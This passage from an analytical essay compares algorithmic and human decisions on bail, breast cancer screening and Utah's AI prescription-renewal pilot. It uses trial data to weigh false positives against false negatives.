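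The argument requires two conditions besides random assignment. First, the arrested person must not know whether the judge saw the score, so that the score can affect behaviour only through the decision. Second, the score must not affect the judge's later cases. This is harder to guarantee because the same judge decided cases in both groups. A judge might apply something learned from the score in one case to a later case without a score, which would make the two groups look more alike. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) shows that randomising case by case gives biased results when people adapt to a tool in this way. An earlier analysis of the Dane County trial tested for such carry-over and found none, but Wang and Baiocchi note that the test may have been too weak to detect it. Of the 274 trials of algorithmic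 assistance they reviewed, only 51 addressed the issue.

### The score as advice

Seeing the score reduced how often the judge disagreed with it, from 30% of cases to 24%. But Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in the judge's false negatives, false positives or total errors, either overall or among men, women, white or non-white arrestees.

This result rules out a large effect of the advice but not a modest one. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues calculate in *Supporting Information for Does AI help humans make better decisions?* that a trial with 2,000 cases would detect a true change of 10 percentage points in the error rate 82% of the time, but a change of 5 points only 30% of the time. Advice can change decisions more in other settings. The same supplement describes an earlier trial in which a simple risk tool, together with telephone reminders, raised the share of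 defendants released without payment from 14% to 60%, with no significant change in missed court dates.

Showing the score only in selected cases would have helped little. The best rule the researchers found, showing it only for people with fairly high scores and a flag for violence, would have cut total errors by about one percentage point.

### What the trial can say about the score alone

Deciding whether to replace the judge requires a different comparison, between the judge's decisions and those based on the score alone. The trial never used the score alone to decide a case, but its recommendation was recorded for every case. Where the judge's decision matched the recommendation, replacing the judge would change nothing. Where the judge released someone for whom the score recommended cash bail, the records show whether that person committed a new crime. What is missing is whether the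 people given cash bail against the score's recommendation would have committed a new crime if the judge had released them.

In the group where the judge decided without the score, 195 people fall into the known category and 89 into the unknown one. Suppose, for illustration, that 60 of the 195 committed a new crime. Replacing the judge would then have removed 60 false negatives and added 135 false positives. What happens with the 89 depends on how they would have behaved:

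| | If none of the 89 would have committed a new crime | If all 89 would have |
|---|---|---|
| Change in false negatives | −60 | +29 |
| Change in false positives | +46 | +135 |
| Change in total errors | −14 | +164 |

In the case most favourable to the score, it makes 46 more false positives and 60 fewer false negatives than the judge, so the judge does less harm whenever r, the harm of a false positive relative to a false negative, is above 60 ÷ 46, or about 1.3. In the least favourable case, the score makes more errors of both kinds, so it does more harm whatever the value of r. We can therefore conclude from data like these that the judge is better if false positives are harmful enough, but there is no value of r at which we can conclude that the score is better.

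Random assignment narrows the bounds somewhat. Among people for whom the score recommended release, the judge released 89% when shown the score and 85% when not. The additional releases reveal a few more outcomes, and because the two groups are alike, the researchers can use those outcomes to limit the possibilities in the group without the score.

In the real data, the score alone produced a substantially higher share of false positives than the judge. The difference in false negatives was generally not statistically significant. For new crime, the judge was preferable if a false positive was at least 1.78 times as bad as a false negative, and the score was not preferable at any ratio from 0.01 to 100.

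At cost ratios of 1.78 and above, a statistical test at the 5% level favours the judge. Below 1.78, the trial data don't show whether the judge or the score does less harm, so the figure is not a break-even point. This ambiguous range includes a ratio of 1, so a county that cared only about accuracy could not have chosen between the two on these data. It also includes the estimates that Chouldechova cites, which put the ratio at 0.38 or less. Among non-white arrestees, the score made significantly more errors in total, while for white arrestees and for women the comparison was ambiguous at every ratio.

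The threshold depends on which outcome counts as a failure. In the 2024 version, the judge was preferable at ratios of 1.63 or higher when the outcome was a missed court date (18% of people), and at 0.35 or higher when it was a violent crime (only 5%). When an outcome is that rare, most of the extra cash bail under the score falls on people who would not have caused it.

The bounds are wider when the machine would more often release someone whom the judge did not. This happened in 9% of cases in Dane County. Ben-Michael and colleagues also applied the method to sentencing records for 3,521 people in Pennsylvania. In 27% of those cases, judges had imprisoned someone for whom a risk tool predicted no new arrest, and the bounds were too wide to show whether the tool or the judges made fewer errors. A tool designed to reduce imprisonment will usually disagree with judges by favoring release for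 people they detained, and past records are least informative about those cases.

### Two other replacements for the judge

The researchers also compared the judge with a rule of never setting cash bail. The rule did less harm than the judge once a false positive was roughly twice as bad as a false negative. The trial's results start to favour the judge over the score at a ratio of 1.78, and at only slightly higher ratios they favour the blanket rule over the judge. For arrestees as a whole, the trial does not show the judge to be the best of the three at any ratio. The method may also make cash bail look better than it is, because it counts bail as the right decision for anyone who would commit a crime on a signature bond, including people who would pay the bail and commit the crime anyway.

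The other candidate was Llama 3, an open language model that Meta released in 2024. The researchers gave it the same facts that the PSA uses and asked it to weigh the risk of needless incarceration against the risks of release. It was harsher than the judge in every group, with many more false positives and no clear reduction in false negatives. Llama 3 is far weaker than current models, so this result is weak evidence of how a language model would do in late 2026. A newer model given the same few facts would still have less information about the person than the judge does.

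### The New York simulation

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, reached a much more favourable conclusion about machines. They trained a model on New York City bail cases and simulated what would have happened if it had decided whom to jail. Choosing defendants by predicted risk could have cut crime by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no more crime. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that "crime" here mainly means failure to appear in court. The US Justice Department's Bureau of Justice Assistance explains in its digest of the paper that failure to appear was the only legal ground for the decision in the city's non-felony cases.

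The study had no randomised advice, but it could compare the model with judges because courts assign cases to judges more or less at random and some judges are more lenient than others. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80 of 100 similar ones. The researchers can take the lenient judge's 90 and treat the ten with the highest risk predicted by the model as jailed. This leaves 80 released defendants whose behaviour is on record, to compare with the strict judge's 80. If fewer of the model's 80 miss court, the model chose better than the strict judge.

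This works only for making a lenient judge stricter. A model that replaced every judge would also release some people whom even the most lenient judges jail, and nobody knows what those people would have done if released. Kleinberg and colleagues ran the simulation under several assumptions about what judges might have seen in these defendants that the records omit. The estimated gains remained large, but the headline numbers depend on these assumptions, unlike the Dane County comparison of the judge with and without the score.

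The risk score's gain over the judges came partly from the judges' inconsistency. Strict judges jailed more people than lenient ones, but they drew the extra people from across the whole range of predicted risk instead of jailing the next riskiest defendants. Judges also gave too much weight to the current charge, releasing high-risk people accused of something minor and treating low-risk people as dangerous when the charge was serious. A model trained only to imitate the judges' decisions did better than the judges, presumably because it applied their habits without the day-to-day variation.

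### Which judges make the mistakes

An average over all judges may hide both poor and very good judges. *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2024) re-examined the New York data without assuming how judges weigh the two kinds of error. A judge who releases many risky people may put great weight on avoiding jail, which is a preference and not a mistake. But suppose the people a judge releases from one group offend at a higher rate than the highest possible rate among the people the same judge jails from another group. Then no single weighting of the two errors explains the decisions, and the judge must be misjudging the risks.

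By this test, at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, Rambachan found that a model would improve on the judges if it took over only the decisions in which they made such mistakes. The results of replacing all of the judges' decisions were ambiguous and depended on how one valued the two kinds of error. The same data thus provide a much weaker case for full replacement than the original simulation suggested.

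Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied a large mid-Atlantic city where judges saw an algorithm's recommendation and often overrode it. They compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If a judge released 70% of defendants, they estimated what would have happened if the algorithm had released the 70% with the lowest risk scores. To estimate what detained defendants would have done if released, they compared judges who released different shares of similar low-scoring defendants, and extended the trend to a judge who released them all.

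With their overrides, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. The other 10% beat it, but the sample had only 62 judges, so that is about six people. On average the overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by picking at random which recommendations to override.

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, but differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they said they gave more weight to mental health, drug problems and money, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. Weaker judges also reacted to irrelevant events. They became more likely to detain low-risk people after a hearing for a different defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on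 release. The better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement, but otherwise had similar backgrounds and experience.

### Why the results differ

The studies tested different tools. The PSA adds up points for nine facts, with weights rounded so that court staff can calculate it easily. The New York model combined many decision trees and learned from the city's own cases. Evidence that one tool does worse than a judge is therefore only weak evidence about the other. The judges differed too, since the Dane County results come from one county's court. If judges vary as much as Angelova and colleagues found, comparing judges with the same score could give a different result in a county with an unusually good judge than in a neighbouring county.

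The threshold matters at least as much. In the Dane County comparison, the score flagged 36% of people and the judge about 25%. More false positives are almost unavoidable with a difference that large, even if the score is just as good at ranking people by risk. The New York and mid-Atlantic studies held the number of releases fixed. That has a useful consequence, because for any set of cases

false positives − false negatives = people flagged − people who would offend.

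If two ways of deciding flag the same number of people in the same cases, the one with fewer false negatives also has fewer false positives, by the same number. It therefore does less harm however bad a false negative is relative to a false positive, provided that the errors within each kind are equally bad. The Dane County trial doesn't separate the effect of a change in threshold from the effect of a change in skill, so it gives grounds for rejecting the score as the county had set it up but doesn't show that the judge is better at distinguishing higher-risk people from lower-risk ones.

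A county could use the same data to check whether the problem is the PSA's cutoff or how it ranks people. The bounds apply to any rule the county can calculate from the recorded facts, so it could test the PSA with a stricter cutoff that sets cash bail for only a quarter of people. If the score still had more false positives than the judges, the problem would be its ranking.

The studies also rest on different assumptions. Dane County's randomisation supports a comparison with few assumptions, but leaves the answer unknown over wide ranges. The New York and mid-Atlantic studies produce single estimates by assuming that judges receive similar defendants and that the researchers know what judges are trying to achieve. The second assumption is safer for bail than for sentencing, because bail judges are legally supposed to consider only the risk of misconduct. It can still fail if, for example,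 a judge releases a high-risk mother so that her children have a carer. The data would count that release as a false negative, though the judge may have knowingly accepted the risk.

### Mistakes that nobody sees

A person detained needlessly cannot prove that they would have come back to court, and a judge who later lowers the bail cannot give back the days spent in jail. A wrongful release, by contrast, is easy to find because it results in a new arrest or a missed court date, and people can trace it to whoever signed the order. The Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides?*, an article on algorithms and bail, suggests that this imbalance may push decision-makers to be harsher than they should be.

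Replacing the judge doesn't remove that pressure, since someone still has to choose the score's cutoff and answer for the people it releases. It could also make errors harder to study. In Dane County, the judge gave about 75% of people a signature bond, and their behaviour afterwards showed whether the decision was right. The score would have given one to 64%. A county that switched to the score would set cash bail more often and learn the outcomes of fewer decisions. Its visible error count could fall simply because more of its mistakes were false positives, which it can't observe.

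Some false negatives are easier to remedy than others. A court can reschedule a missed hearing, but it cannot undo an assault. The New York simulation mostly counted missed court dates, which makes jailing fewer people more attractive than preventing more failures. A city that realistically weighed the harm of a week in jail against that of a missed hearing would probably use most of the model's gain to jail fewer people.

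False positives also differ in how much harm they do, but the Dane County data do not distinguish between them. A defendant with savings who is given unnecessary cash bail can pay it, go home and usually recover the deposit after attending court, while one without savings stays in jail and may lose a job before the next hearing. A single cost ratio for cash bail averages over both cases, so a county would need to know how many of the people it flags can pay before deciding whether 1.78 is a high or a low bar.

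## Missed cancers and false recalls in breast screening

In breast screening, researchers can count both missed cancers and false recalls, for the human process and for a machine. Sending a woman home does not stop a cancer from growing, and most missed cancers are found later. Courts have worse evidence, because a court that detains someone never learns what that person would have done if released.

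Screening programmes invite healthy women for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breasts, every two or three years. In most of Europe two radiologists read each mammogram (double reading), and an arbitrator or panel settles disagreements. If the readers or arbitrators suspect cancer, the programme recalls the woman for further scans and sometimes a biopsy, the removal of tissue for testing. This section treats recall as the flagged outcome, so a false positive is a woman without breast cancer whom the programme recalls, and a false negative is a woman with breast cancer whom it does not. A single reader or machine can also flag a scan, but arbitrators may overrule that flag before the programme recalls the woman.

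An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next scheduled round. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* describes these cancers as typically more aggressive than others and calls their frequency a central measure of how well screening works. According to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), a radiologist could have spotted an estimated 20–30% of them on the earlier mammogram.

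Without follow-up, a study can count only the cancers that the programme's own radiologists found, so it partly measures agreement with them. *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* compared an AI system with the first human readers on 249,402 screenings in southern Denmark, with the AI's threshold set to match the readers' sensitivity. The AI flagged 1,166 of the cancers found at screening, and the first readers flagged 1,252. The AI also flagged 126 interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, while the readers flagged 39. The totals were nearly equal, at 1,292 and 1,291, but without follow-up the AI would have seemed to miss 86 more cancers than the readers.

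### Three ways to divide the work

In the randomised MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), Swedish researchers kept at least one human reader for every scan. They assigned about 106,000 women to standard double reading or to reading supported by Transpara, a commercial AI system that scores each mammogram from 1 to 10. In the AI-supported group, one radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10 (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026, *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*). The radiologists could see the system's marks on scans scored 8 to 10. The full results, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, showed a 44% lower reading workload with AI support.

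| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers within two years | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women falsely recalled | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Large interval cancers | 38 | 48 |
| Interval cancers of aggressive subtypes | 43 | 59 |

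ecancer reports that AI support reduced interval cancers by 12%. But HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18 for the ratio of the two rates, so the true effect could be anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The trial is good evidence that AI support did not make screening much worse, and weak evidence that it prevented interval cancers. It also covered only one round of screening. The radiologist Wendie Berg told Hall (2026), in *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI*, that it is unclear whether the benefits will last.

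A Spanish trial called AITIC went further and tested a strategy in which no human read low-risk scans. In *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis*, Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues (2026) compared this strategy with ordinary double reading on scans of the same 31,301 women. Transpara classified scans scored 1 to 7 as normal, and two radiologists read the rest with its support. The AI strategy cut the radiologists' workload by 63.6% and raised detection from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women. It also raised recalls by 14.8%, from 4.8% to 5.5% of women.

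The higher detection rate doesn't show that leaving scans unread is safe. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* reports that 54 cancers were found only by the AI strategy and 24 only by double reading. The AI strategy recalled nobody whose scan went unread, so all 54 must have come from scans that radiologists read, and the gain in detection came from giving AI support to two human readers. Replacing the readers of the other 19,917 scans saved 39,834 readings and avoided some false recalls, but missed 11 cancers that double reading had found.

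The third design tested whether AI could replace one of the two readers. Researchers from Google and the British National Health Service (NHS) ran Google's system on stored mammograms from 115,973 women and checked the results against 39 months of follow-up. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports a sensitivity of 0.541 for the AI and 0.437 for the first human reader. Specificity was 0.943 for the AI and 0.952 for the reader. These sensitivities look low because the follow-up includes cancers found up to three years later, some of which may not have been visible on the original scan. When the researchers counted only cancers found at screening, the AI's sensitivity was 0.913.

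The AI would join a team of readers, so comparing whole teams is more relevant than comparing the AI with the first reader alone. In a simulation, Kelly and colleagues replaced the second reader with the AI and kept human arbitration. The team with the AI found 231 cancers that two human readers had missed, but missed 40 that they had found. Total reading time fell by 32%, although arbitrators had 60% more scans to read.

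The AI did especially well on women attending their first screening, who have no earlier mammogram for comparison. It flagged 7.1% of them, compared with 11.8% for the first reader, and found slightly more cancers. Because it made fewer false positives and missed no more cancers, the choice for these women does not depend on how the two errors are weighted. Among women who had been screened before, the AI found more cancers than the readers but also flagged more women. A programme could therefore reasonably replace one reader with the AI for first screens and keep both readers for later ones.

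Other studies show smaller gains on average. Sossavi and colleagues pooled 13 studies, most of them simulations on old data, covering about a million screenings, and found almost no overall change in detection or recalls. Evidence on AI with no human reader is mixed. In a Swedish trial of 55,581 women included in their review, AI alone found 4.43 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 4.50 for double reading, and led to about half as many recalls. But Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues (2025), in *ESR Essentials*, describe a German study of more than a million mammograms in which an AI system working alone was less accurate than unaided radiologists.

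### How the margin decides the verdict

All three research teams tested whether the AI was "non-inferior" to the human process. In such a test, researchers set a non-inferiority margin in advance, which is how much worse the new method may be on some measure and still pass. The method passes if the unfavourable end of the confidence interval is within that margin.

| | Measure | Margin | What the margin allows | Measured change | Result |
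|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI | Interval cancers | 20%, relative | 0.35 more per 1,000 women | 0.21 fewer | Pass |
| AITIC | Recalls | 5%, relative | 2.4 more per 1,000 women | 7 more | Fail |
| NHS and Google | Specificity | 5 percentage points | 50 more false flags per 1,000 healthy women | 9 more | Pass |

The NHS and Google study and AITIC found similar increases in the share of women flagged or recalled but reached opposite verdicts. The Google system's specificity was 0.9 points lower than the first reader's, which means about nine extra false flags per 1,000 healthy women. The first reader made 48, and the study's 5-point margin allowed about 50 more, so the AI could have doubled the number of false flags and still passed. AITIC's recall increase would easily have met that margin, since even the top of its confidence interval is about one point. The Google system's flag rate was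 6.5%, against 5.5% for the first reader. That 18% relative increase would have failed AITIC's test.

Kelly and colleagues agreed on their margin before the study began and defend it as strict by the standards of earlier screening studies. They also acknowledge that a small fall in specificity can mean a large relative increase in unnecessary investigations.

A 5-point margin for both sensitivity and specificity allows very different numbers of errors, because few women have cancer. In this study about 17 in every 1,000 did, so a 5-point loss of sensitivity would mean fewer than one extra missed cancer per 1,000 women screened, while a 5-point loss of specificity would mean about 49 extra false flags. Setting both margins in women per 1,000 screened would show this trade-off before the trial starts.

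The MASAI trial narrowly met its noninferiority test for interval cancers. ReachMD's *AI-Supported Mammography Met Noninferiority For Interval Cancers* (2026) gives the margin as 20%, and the upper limit of the confidence interval was 18% more interval cancers. The same data would not have shown noninferiority with a 15% margin.

### How many false recalls one more cancer is worth

A pass or fail on each measure separately doesn't show whether finding more cancers justifies the extra recalls. In AITIC, the AI strategy found 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 among the 17,333 women who had ordinary digital mammography, and recall rose "by 1.3%". This must mean 1.3 percentage points, or 13 women per 1,000, because that gives about 225 extra recalls in this group. The whole trial had roughly 222, and recall barely changed among the other women, who had tomosynthesis, a layered form of mammography.

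Dividing 13 by 1.6 gives about eight extra recalls for each extra cancer found. One of those eight women has cancer, so about seven of the recalls are false.

Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin proposed a way to judge such exchanges in 2006. Their statistic, net benefit, is

net benefit = (true positives ÷ n) − (false positives ÷ n) × t ÷ (1 − t),

where n is the number of people and t is the threshold for recall, expressed as a probability of cancer. The term t ÷ (1 − t) is the cost ratio, so a threshold of 10% treats a missed cancer as nine times as bad as a false recall. Recalling nobody has a net benefit of zero, so a method with a negative net benefit does more harm than reading no scans at all.

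For digital mammography in AITIC, the AI strategy led to 13 extra recalls per 1,000 women, of which 1.6 found cancer and 11.4 were false. The change in net benefit per 1,000 women is therefore 1.6 − 11.4 × t ÷ (1 − t), where t is the threshold. At a threshold of 5%, the AI strategy gains the equivalent of 1.0 extra cancer found. It gains 0.3 at 10% and loses 0.4 at 15%. The two strategies break even at about 12%, or one cancer for every eight recalls.

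A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of thresholds. The counts for the whole trial, which includes tomosynthesis, give these points on the curves:

| Threshold | False recalls accepted per cancer found | Net benefit per 1,000, double reading | Net benefit per 1,000, AI strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 4.1 | 4.8 |
| 10% | 9 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 15% | 5.7 | −1.0 | −1.1 |

Double reading has a higher net benefit than the AI strategy only at thresholds above about 13.5%, where both net benefits are negative. On these figures, anyone who thinks double reading is worth doing should prefer the AI strategy, even though it failed the non-inferiority test for recalls. The net benefit calculation is more informative than that test because it weighs the extra recalls against the cancers they revealed. However, it gives every cancer equal weight, although some are less worth finding than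 others.

### Harmless cancers and aggressive ones

Some cancers found by screening would never have caused symptoms in the woman's lifetime. Finding one is called overdiagnosis, and it can lead to surgery, radiotherapy or drugs that do her no good. Once doctors have treated a cancer, nobody can learn whether it would have stayed harmless, which is medicine's version of the selective labels problem. An error table therefore counts an overdiagnosis as a true positive, and researchers can only estimate how common overdiagnosis is across a population. Allegretto's *Breast cancer overdiagnosis rates are low in mammography screening* reports an estimate for the NHS programme of 3.7% of screen-detected cancers, or about three per 1,000 women.

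The share of cancers that would never have caused trouble could be higher among the extra cancers an AI system finds. In MASAI, AI-supported reading found 76 more cancers at screening than standard screening did, but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. The two groups were nearly the same size and should have started with about the same number of cancers, yet doctors diagnosed 65 more in the AI group. Some of these were probably early finds that standard screening would catch in a later round, while others may never have caused trouble. If the AI group has correspondingly fewer cancers in later rounds, most of the 65 were early finds.

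Overdiagnosis can also inflate sensitivity, which MASAI calculated as the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. Screening found 262 cancers without AI support and 338 with it. If AI support had prevented none of the 93 interval cancers seen without it, sensitivity would still have risen from 73.8% (262 of 355) to 78.4% (338 of 431), about two thirds of the reported increase. The number of interval cancers is a better test of benefit, since finding harmless cancers cannot reduce it. MASAI's most encouraging result is therefore the fall in interval cancers of aggressive subtypes, from 59 to 43, although chance could explain a difference that small.

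AITIC gives more reason for caution. OncoDaily reports that the AI strategy found 10.1% more invasive cancers and 35% more carcinomas in situ, which are abnormal cells that have not spread into surrounding tissue and may never do so. Double reading found 198 cancers and the AI strategy found 228, so those percentages imply that the net gain of 30 consisted of 16 invasive cancers and 14 in situ, the kind most likely to be harmless.

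Suppose, at the extreme, that none of the in situ cancers mattered. The AI strategy would then have produced about 192 extra false recalls to find 16 extra invasive cancers, or 12 for each. It would be better than double reading only if missing an invasive cancer is at least 12 times as bad as a false recall. Double reading would be better than recalling nobody if missing an invasive cancer is at least about eight times as bad. Between those two ratios, human double reading would be the best of the three choices, which it never was when every cancer counted equally. Some in situ cancers are dangerous, so the truth lies somewhere between these two calculations. Neither includes the harm of unnecessary treatment, which would count further against the AI strategy.

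British results suggest that most of the extra cancers are serious. Kelly and colleagues classed invasive cancers and high-grade in situ cancers as higher risk. Of the 231 cancers that only the simulated team of human and AI found, 93% were higher risk, as were 88% of the 40 that only the pair of human readers found. But their study could not detect extra overdiagnosis. It counted a cancer only if doctors diagnosed it within 39 months, so an AI flag on a harmless cancer that nobody ever diagnosed would count as a false positive.

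A false recall does less harm than a missed aggressive cancer or an unnecessary operation. The woman is told only that she needs another scan, and further tests usually correct the mistake. But *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* notes that false positives cause anxiety and lead to unnecessary invasive procedures. The harm varies because some women may need only another scan while others need a biopsy.

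Human arbitrators can stop many of these mistakes before the woman hears of them. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026) used an AI system as an extra reader for 10,889 women in Aberdeen. It flagged 1,345 scans that double reading had passed as normal. Radiologists reviewed these scans, recalled 55 women and found 11 cancers. They spent no more than 30 seconds on most scans, and they often dismissed a flag because an earlier mammogram showed the same feature.

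Each of the 1,290 dismissed flags took a radiologist a little time to review. Without that review, the service would have recalled another 12% of the women screened, when it normally recalled fewer than 5%. A programme that replaces the second reader with AI but keeps the arbitrator therefore takes a much smaller risk than one that acts on the AI's flags directly, even if the AI's error rates are the same.

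### A threshold that no longer fitted

Between November 2023 and February 2024, Kelly and colleagues ran Google's system at 12 London screening sites without letting it affect anyone's care. They had set its threshold using older data, mostly from 2016. At one of the two screening services, the AI flagged 11.3% of women, compared with 3.8% for the first human reader. At the other, the AI flagged 12.3% and the first reader 5.3%.

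Fewer than 1% of these women had a cancer that screening found, so nearly all the extra flags were false. The AI's specificity was therefore roughly 7 points below the readers', outside the 5-point margin it had met on the older scans. The AI still ranked scans equally well, with an AUC of 0.98 on both sets of data, but its threshold no longer suited the scans, partly because hospitals had newer machines. In the older data, the AI had already flagged 10.9% of scans from one newer machine model, compared with 6.3% from its predecessor. The human readers had also become less likely to flag healthy women.

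After about two weeks, the researchers raised the threshold, and the AI's flag rate fell to 6.7% at one service and 10% at the other. Human readers flagged 4.7% at both, so the gap at the second service was still more than 5 percentage points.

In Aberdeen, the AI flagged 14.6% of scans, up from 13.0% in an earlier study at the same site. De Vries and colleagues explain that the vendor had advised recalibrating the system first, but time and governance constraints prevented it.

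A programme can see a rise in flags within weeks, but in Britain it may wait three years to count the interval cancers. If it raises the threshold to bring recalls back to normal, it could miss more cancers without knowing. Recall rates therefore help detect drift but cannot show whether a new threshold is safe. A programme could get earlier evidence by having radiologists read a random sample of the scans that the AI passes as normal.

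### What screening programmes allow

The NHS programme still requires two human readers, according to Kelly and colleagues, so replacing one would need new national guidelines and changes to its computer system. De Vries and colleagues report that AI is already in routine use at some clinics in the United States and Hungary, and in the screening programme of Denmark's Capital Region. In the Danish programme, recalls fell by 20.5% and reading workload by 33.5%, while detection rose by one cancer per 1,000 women, so using AI need not increase recalls. Lund University reports that many Swedish regions have also begun to introduce AI-supported screening.

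Professional advice is more cautious than some of this practice. Schiaffino and colleagues, writing for the European Society of Breast Imaging, say that AI could at least partly replace one of two readers if programmes monitor the results closely. But they treat current tools as optional aids whose findings a radiologist may overrule without giving a reason. The AITIC researchers asked for more work on the legal and safety implications of clearing scans without a radiologist reading them, according to Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. The European results also don't transfer directly to the United States, where one radiologist usually reads each mammogram and replacing that reader would leave no human reader.

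In November 2026, England began a much larger trial, called EDITH, which will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years and cost £10 million (CNA, *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial*, 2026). It will test at 30 sites whether software can replace the second human reader (Yesil, *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*, 2026). If recruitment takes the full three years, interval cancers among the last women to join could still be appearing in 2032.

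## Agreement with doctors as the test for prescription renewals in Utah

Utah is testing an AI system that renews prescriptions, and has so far judged it mainly by its agreement rate, the share of cases in which the AI and a reviewing doctor reach the same decision. This rate is quick to collect and requires no follow-up of patients, but it misses any mistake that the doctor and the AI both make. Utah's trial has no check comparable to the one available in breast screening, where researchers can compare a system's results with the cancers that doctors later find.

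In this section, a positive means that the AI escalates a request to a doctor instead of renewing the prescription. A false positive is an escalation when the prescription was fine to renew, and a false negative is a renewal when the request needed a doctor's attention first.

### The agreement and its three phases

Doctronic offers a medical chatbot and paid video visits with doctors. Its AI can renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days under an agreement that Utah announced in January 2026. The list includes blood pressure tablets, antidepressants, birth control and blood thinners, but no controlled substances or injections. The AI cannot start a new drug or change a dose. In the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, which the parties signed in October 2025, the state promises not to enforce certain licensing rules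 for 12 months. The federal Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press in *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The AI looks up the prescription in Surescripts, a network that holds pharmacy records, and asks the patient what the drug is for and whether it works. It also asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in health. If clinical guidelines support a renewal, the AI sends the prescription to a pharmacy, marked as coming from an AI. Otherwise it refers the request to a doctor. The AI can approve a request alone but cannot refuse one alone on medical grounds. Some laws on insurance claims require the same asymmetry. But if the AI cannot match the patient to the prescription, it turns the patient away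 with an email address for technical support, and no doctor considers the request.

Schedule B of the agreement, which contains the company's proposal, withdraws the doctors in stages.

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal decision | Before the prescription reaches the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal decision | After the AI has issued it |
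| 3 | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month | After the AI has issued it |

Fierce Healthcare's article *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes phase two as a check on 10% of cases, but the signed agreement requires doctors to review all of them. In the official announcement, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, the state senator who sponsored the law behind the pilot said it would support human judgment and not replace it. That describes phase one, but in phase three at least nine in ten of the AI's renewals would reach patients without a doctor's review.

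Schedule B sets no pass mark on any measure for moving from one phase to the next, whereas the breast screening trials fixed their non-inferiority margins in advance. It lists measures that the company will benchmark, starting with the AI's approval rate, its agreement with doctors and the share of prescriptions that reach the pharmacy. Later phases add how often patients and pharmacists ask for a doctor, how satisfied patients are and how long a renewal takes. Some of these would be poor guides to safety even with a pass mark, since the approval rate rises whenever the AI becomes more lenient.

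Under the agreement as written, a phase ends when enough patients have gone through it. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), state officials told the state's medical board that phase one must also demonstrate "consistent safety" before phase two begins, but they did not say what results would meet that standard. The state can end the agreement at any time and for any reason, but nobody outside can tell in advance what would make it do so.

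### The first results

The evidence before the launch also measured agreement with doctors. Doctronic's proposal cites a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits in which its AI and the doctors chose the same leading diagnosis in 81% of cases and matching treatment plans in 99.2%. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that these figures impressed the Department of Commerce. But the company's founders co-wrote the study, and urgent care mostly deals with new complaints, while a renewal depends on how a long-standing condition has changed.

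In May 2026 the state released results from the first five months. As TechTarget reports in *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. The first reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9%. Reviewers called 31% of the escalations overly cautious. If that means they would have renewed, the percentages imply the following for every 1,000 requests:

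| | Doctor would hold back the renewal | Doctor would renew |
|---|---|---|
| AI escalated | 193 | 87 |
| AI recommended renewal | 65 | 655 |

The 91% covers only the bottom row. Across all requests, the AI and the first doctor agreed in 848 of 1,000 cases, or 85%. Renewing every prescription would have matched the first doctor in 742 cases, or 74%. The first doctor wanted to hold back the other 258 requests, and the AI escalated 193 of those. If the first doctor was always right, the AI's sensitivity was 75%, meaning it missed a quarter of the requests that needed a doctor.

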